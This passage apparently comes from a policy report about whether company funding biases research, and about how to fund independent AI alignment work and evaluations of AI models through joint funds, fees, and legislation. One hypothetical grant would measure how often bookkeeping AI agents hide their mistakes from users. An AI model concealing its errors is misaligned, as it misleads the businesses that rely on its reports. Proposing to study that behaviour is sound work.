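Early research on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, shows the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that studies done before human testing had an average effect of 1.99 when no company paid, 0.73 when only companies paid, and 0.67 when companies shared the cost. The company-only group had just three studies and the shared group had 12, so the small difference between their averages means little.

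The figure may be higher because a company still choosing a drug to develop wants an accurate answer, while an academic gets a better paper from a striking result. A company's preference for good news probably grows as its product gets closer to the market, and tests of finished AI models come very late in development. If Orrery paid for a comparison of its bookkeeping agent with last year's version, the results could be accurate without showing that three rival agents made fewer mistakes.

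### Company ties in technology research

In technology, researchers have mostly studied who has ties to companies. An early example is a 2021 paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla that compared large technology companies' influence on universities with the tobacco industry's. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces the comparison and argues that companies facing regulation have an interest in confusing the evidence about risks. As an example, it cites an article calling for science-based AI policy that did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

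The comparison with tobacco helps identify methods of influence, but it can't show how often AI companies use them. Broader counts show that ties to companies are common. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but it does not establish whether the conflicts did harm. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It found that company-funded papers became more common and more influential over time, and increasingly cited one another. If that continues, critical findings by independent researchers may have less effect on company-funded research.

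The most detailed study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 social media papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had an author who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three to five years. Only 20% of all the papers disclosed any such tie. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

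The 49% figure may overstate the problem, because it counts a paper if any of its authors had a tie, and only 21% of the 1,210 authors did. If those authors were spread at random, a paper with four authors would have about a 61% chance of including at least one. A tie can also be slight, such as one paper written with a company employee four years earlier, and it counts even if the new paper is about another company's platform.

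The ties are very unevenly distributed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted the years in which each author was funded by or collaborated with each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties. A third of the academic editors also had ties, none of which the journals disclosed. Papers with ties had about twice the impact of the others, including in news coverage and policy documents.

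Companies' public records probably leave out a lot of funding. When the team checked editors' CVs, public sources had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. The team had industry ties too. Google had paid for two members to stay at a conference, and their research center had received money and cloud credits from Microsoft. The team disclosed all of this, while most of the papers it studied disclosed less.

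The papers fell into five groups by topic. Company ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation, which directs attention to users. They were unusually rare in research on platform dynamics (such as how a platform spreads false headlines), which is more likely to reveal harm caused by the platform's design.

This is consistent with companies drawing attention away from their products. But in research on mental health, which could also embarrass a platform, ties were about as common as expected. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether company money changed what researchers studied or companies supported people who already preferred safer topics. They also didn't rate how critical the findings were, so the study can't show whether researchers with ties who did study platforms criticized them less often.

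The pattern is different in AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares papers from AI companies with papers from leading universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses of AI after release, so the low figure for companies does not by itself suggest that they avoid the subject. Six company papers and 16 academic papers dealt with how AI systems influence people's behavior, which is close to the overall ratio of about 2.5 academic papers for each company paper.

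If companies were steering only their own employees away from these topics, academics would probably have done far more to fill the gap. Most of the neglect must have other causes, such as a lack of access to companies' data on how people use AI models. Company funding of academics could also contribute. The comparison can't rule this out, because the academic group includes researchers who take company money.

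### A comparison that could detect suppression

The number of critical papers a program publishes is not enough to establish suppression, which means that someone stopped a finding from appearing. A program may publish few because its researchers prefer theory, lack access to the products, or test products that turn out to work well. A funder can also quietly block the most damaging paper while several other critical ones are published.

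NSF's other grants could help show whether Amazon's involvement reduced criticism of Amazon, because they funded similar researchers without its money. According to Brookings, the agency began funding 21 exploratory projects on AI's effects on society in 2018, and planned to continue fairness research in its general computing programs after the partnership with Amazon ended. Someone could match those projects to the joint ones by year and subject, then have reviewers who don't know who funded each project read all the resulting papers.

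The reviewers should also count criticism of rival companies. Suppose researchers with only NSF money reported 20 faults in Amazon's products and 40 in Google's and Microsoft's, while the same number of joint grantees reported five in Amazon's and 40 in the rivals'. A general preference for theory among the joint grantees could not explain the lower count for Amazon, because it would have reduced their criticism of Google's and Microsoft's products too.

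Even that result would not show who was responsible, because researchers who dislike Amazon might never have applied for its money. Comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed a joint grant would help, since those applicants were also willing to take the money and had proposals of similar quality. NSF could identify those applicants from the reviewers' ratings. But both groups would have written their proposals for the same call, so this comparison would miss any effect of the call itself, which the comparison with matched NSF projects would capture.

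Someone would also have to compare each funded proposal with the team's publications to distinguish suppression from a change of plan. If a team proposed to test four speech recognizers but reported on only three, an investigator could ask what happened to the fourth. Medical researchers can already make some such comparisons because many trials publish a protocol. NSF holds the proposals for the fairness program, but it would need to protect applicants' unpublished ideas.

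The fairness program alone may be too small to give a clear answer. If one project in ten would normally criticize an Amazon product, 34 projects would produce three or four such criticisms, and even a large drop from that number could be due to chance. A clear answer would require data from several programs with company funders, all using the same definition of a critical finding. The Alignment Project could not add much yet, since none of the six projects described earlier tests a product that a funder now sells.

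## Ways to pay for outside alignment and evaluation research

Nobody has measured whether company money suppresses criticism of AI products, so anyone who sets up a program has to allow for the possibility. The cases suggest different arrangements for research on alignment methods and for evaluations of products. Chip makers controlled nearly every stage of the research they paid for, and this seems to have done little harm because a false result would have hurt them. The drink companies had no formal say over the alcohol trial, yet their involvement discredited it before it produced any results.

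AI companies can safely play a large part in methods research. Their engineers can suggest problems, supply examples of failures and advise the researchers. The Alignment Project comes close to a good arrangement for this work, though it needs clearer terms on publication and someone independent to test the finished methods. But in an evaluation, the company should do little more than pay and give access. It should not choose the evaluator, the question or the version of the model.

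One program can fund both methods research and evaluation if it keeps separate budgets for them. All the funders like methods research, so it would probably crowd out evaluation if the two shared a budget.

### A joint fund with two committees

The Health Effects Institute is the best model for the evaluation budget because its sponsors have kept funding its research even when the findings count against them. One committee selects and supervises its studies, and another reviews the results. An AI fund could copy this structure but would have to change some details.

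The first change is to how the board is chosen. At the institute, EPA and the car makers must both accept its members. This works best when the two sides want different answers. Governments and AI developers both want people to adopt AI, so they might easily agree on a board that avoids awkward questions. A national academy of sciences could instead nominate seven members, and the government and the developers could each reject up to two. The board would appoint both committees without consulting the funders. Committee members who had worked for a developer or taken its money in the past four years could advise on its models but not vote.

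For methods research, the developers could publish a list of problems, as the Semiconductor Research Corporation's members do, and the selection committee could add its own. For evaluations, the committee would set the topics after a public consultation that gave developers' comments no extra weight. It could also reserve a fifth of the evaluation budget for proposals outside those topics. Ana Reyes could then apply for a grant to count how often bookkeeping agents hide their mistakes, without presenting the count as part of a new method.

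Each developer would sign an access agreement with the fund when it joined. The fund would then request access on an evaluator's behalf, so developers would have less opportunity to reward friendly evaluators by inviting them back. The agreement would list the models it covers, the level of access to each, and how long the developer must keep a tested version available after publication. If a developer turned down a request, an arbitrator both sides had accepted in advance would rule within days. A developer that ignored the ruling would owe a penalty, and the fund would publish the refusal.

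The agreement also has to cover computing. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models, and OpenAI paid for them. The fund could buy tokens from the developers, but much of the money they contributed would then go straight back to them. It would be better to require each developer to provide free tokens as well as cash, and to let the selection committee decide how to divide the tokens among the evaluators.

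When an evaluation ended, the developer would have 30 days to point out trade secrets and security risks. The review committee would decide what to remove and tell readers what kind of information it had removed. It would then publish the report, whatever the findings, with a commentary on the report's strengths and weaknesses.

The Health Effects Institute's pace would be too slow for AI evaluation. Its energy program took three years to get from its first awards to its first research reports, and an AI developer would replace its models several times in that period. An evaluator could therefore publish a short statement of the main findings as soon as the 30 days were over, with a warning that the committee had not yet reviewed them. Some early statements would be wrong, which would be unfair to the developer, but a correct finding has little value if nobody uses the model any more.

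A bigger weakness of the design is that developers can refuse to join. A developer that refused would pay nothing, and nobody would test its models on the fund's terms. Car makers had a reason to join because the law already required them to test their emissions. A government could give AI developers a similar reason by requiring outside evaluations and accepting the fund's reports as proof of compliance.

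### What the fund loses when a funder leaves

Suppose the fund has a budget of £10 million a year for five years. Each year, the government pays £6 million and four developers pay £1 million each. After the second year, one developer dislikes an evaluation and leaves.

If the funders had promised to pay annually and one developer left after year two, the fund would lose that developer's last three payments, a total of £3 million. If all four developers left then, it would lose £12 million. If each developer had paid its full £5 million at the start, the fund would lose nothing in either case. If developers had to give two years' notice, one that gave notice at the end of year two would still pay for years three and four, and the fund would lose only its year-five payment.

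| Who leaves after year two | Loss with annual pledges | Loss with two years' notice | Loss if paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | £3 million | £1 million | None |
| All four developers | £12 million | £4 million | None |
| The government | £18 million | £6 million | None |

With annual pledges, if all four developers left, the yearly budget would fall from £10 million to £6 million. If a project cost £300,000 a year, the fund could support 20 projects instead of 33, so 13 teams would have to find other money or stop.

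The developers could easily afford to pay in advance. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called the Alignment Project's £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development. Each developer's £5 million would be less than a fifth of the project's total.

The government's withdrawal would do the most damage, and governments have withdrawn from several of the programs described earlier. Legislatures often approve spending one year at a time, which makes it difficult for a government to pay five years in advance. But the developers' advance payments would help even if the government paid annually. By the end of year two, the fund would have received £20 million from the developers and £12 million from the government, and would have spent £20 million. If the government then withdrew, the remaining £12 million could keep every project going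 for more than a year, long enough for many to finish.

Even if developers pay in advance, each one decides after five years whether to pay again, which puts pressure on the fund to avoid reports that developers dislike. The fund could reduce this pressure by having the developers' terms end in different years, so that an unpopular report would put at most one renewal at immediate risk.

### Public and philanthropic money

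A government that wants to avoid these problems can pay for everything itself. NIH chose to do this in its opioid partnership, where it refused drug companies' cash. For AI, the closest American example may be AI Forge, a university research forum that DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million on interpreting AI models, controlling them and defending them against attack. The agencies also published 15 research challenges.

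If only the government funds a program, no company can punish a researcher by withdrawing from it. But the research has to follow the government's priorities, and AI Forge is for national security applications. A proposal from Reyes to study whether bookkeeping agents mislead small businesses would probably not qualify. The government can also change its priorities, as NSF did in 2025 when it terminated more than 1,700 grants.

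Charitable foundations can share the cost. NSF partnered with two foundations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, on a program on safe AI systems, and invited proposals in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million, and ExecutiveGov reported that they went to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The projects included work on learning algorithms that take safety into account and on training systems to meet a written specification.

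This arrangement suits methods research well because NSF already knows how to run a competition and neither foundation sells AI models. But a private donor can affect what a public agency studies without answering to voters. The $5 million grant came from Open Philanthropy's work on potential risks from advanced AI, and it supported a public program with the same concern. People who consider those risks exaggerated could object much as Yochai Benkler objected to Amazon. Their case is weaker because the foundations were not framing research into their own products, but donors' influence over the choice of topics is still a concern.

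NSF's partnership was also short. Its solicitation had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 and has since been archived. Foundations cannot give evaluators access to a company's models, so adding foundations to a program does little for evaluators.

A foundation can also act alone, and much faster. In July 2026, Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At the exchange rate of OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, the grant is worth about £120 million, more than four times that project's first round. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while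 the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its grants.

Most of the money goes to one organization, Resolution, and Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. About a third of the total, $52 million, depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Resolution has a small budget for outside researchers, but anyone whose ideas appeal to neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving will have to look for funding elsewhere. The Alignment Project spreads the risk of backing a bad idea much more widely, across 60 grants. Resolution would probably reply that funding research through many small academic grants is too slow. It argues that AI developers have tighter feedback loops and more resources, and that outsiders need large teams working closely together to keep up.

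Resolution plans to raise money from several sources later. It expects that a great deal of new philanthropy may come from the OpenAI Foundation and an Anthropic IPO. That could pay for far more alignment research than governments have funded. But if most charitable money for AI safety comes from people and foundations that got rich from AI companies, philanthropy will be a less independent source than it is now. This may not matter much for methods research, but it would be a concern for an evaluator whose report could lower the value of its donor's shares.

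### Compulsory fees

All of these arrangements except government funding rely on voluntary payments. By contrast, drug makers must pay a fee to have the US Food and Drug Administration review a new drug. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, and they came to cover most of the cost of the reviews.

Mandatory fees would solve the main problem with the voluntary fund, because a company that disliked a review couldn't retaliate by withholding its money, and its rivals couldn't gain an advantage by staying out. If the five or so leading AI developers had to cover the fund's entire £10 million a year, each would pay about £2 million.

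The objection is that an agency can come to depend on the companies it regulates, even when each fee is compulsory. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over the fees and how quickly it will review drugs. An agency that would lose most of its reviewers if the law expired is in a poor position to bargain, which gives the industry as a whole influence that no single company has.

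An AI law could avoid the negotiation by tying the fee to a developer's revenue or use of computing power and keeping it in force until the legislature repealed it. The law could also send the money to the joint fund instead of to the agency that decides whether a model may be released, so that the agency's officials would not depend on the developers for their salaries.

### Who would pay and appoint evaluators under the bills in Congress

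*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 that would require some form of testing for advanced AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

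Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover who would pay. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised civil penalties and "an outside set of eyes" but mentioned no fee on developers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the government employs the evaluators, taxpayers would presumably pay for them unless the final bill provides otherwise.

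According to ArcaMax, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have required developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to establish public frameworks for frontier AI. A law could use a similar threshold to decide which developers owe a fee. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

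Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and let AI companies pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

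The ban on payment by results is sensible, but it would still let Orrery replace Reyes after a harsh report. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification, hopes for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. Competition could make verifiers faster and cheaper. But if the companies are the customers, verifiers could compete by being lenient, unless the government regularly checks their work and removes those who do it badly.

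With so few developers, a market may not be needed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government could assess roughly five labs faster and more independently than a new private industry could. It also warns that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Alternatively, the law could make developers pay into a joint fund, whose committee could assign evaluators to companies in rotation. Orrery then could not drop Reyes, and the government would not have to employ every expert itself.

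Two measures outside Congress could take effect sooner. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. It also reports that in early December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with a White House task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies that hire their own auditors under a voluntary agreement can choose sympathetic ones and can stop hiring them.

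### Whether company money adds to public money

The best argument for taking company money is that good research would otherwise go unfunded. The Alignment Project's grants averaged £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million was enough for about 12 of them. The UK AI Security Institute had already found more promising applications than it could fund, and companies helped fund more of them. The EPA similarly got two dollars of research for each dollar it spent on the Health Effects Institute. Company money can also help a program survive a change of government, as the different outcomes of Sematech and Natcast suggest.

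The argument against joint programs is that a government may contribute less once companies start paying. The program would then take on the risks of company funding without supporting more research. The British government might have found another £5.6 million for the Alignment Project if OpenAI had not offered it, since that is a tiny sum for a national budget, but nobody can check whether it would have.

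Drug companies' share of the cost of reviews rose from 27% in 1993 to 75% in 2017, but that doesn't by itself show that their fees displaced public money. The share would have risen just as much if taxpayers had kept paying $73 while fees grew from $27 to $219, and the agency would have had almost three times as much money for reviews. The fee law also forbids the agency to collect fees unless Congress keeps its own funding above a minimum that rises with inflation.

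EPA's treatment of the Health Effects Institute is also weak evidence. The car makers' continuing payments may have made the agency's cut to its grant easier to defend, but EPA was trying to cut its own research by about the same proportion.

The clearest displacement in these cases went in the opposite direction, when Sematech's members cut their own research by about $300 million a year after the government began to subsidize their joint work. An AI developer could similarly pay £1 million a year into the fund and save £3 million by shrinking its own safety team. Developers that join could publish their annual spending on safety research so that outsiders could notice such a cut. The fund could also adopt the Challenge Fund's rule and support only work that would not happen without its money.

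A joint fund could protect its public funding by copying the minimum in the drug fee law, with developers owing their share only while the government paid at least £6 million a year. This is riskier for research than for drug reviews. If the drug fees stopped, companies would have to wait longer to sell new medicines and would soon complain to Congress. If the government stopped paying into the AI fund, the developers' share would stop too, so grantees would lose £10 million a year instead of £6 million, and few people outside the field would notice. It would be safer for the government to set aside its £30 million by law before the first developer paid.
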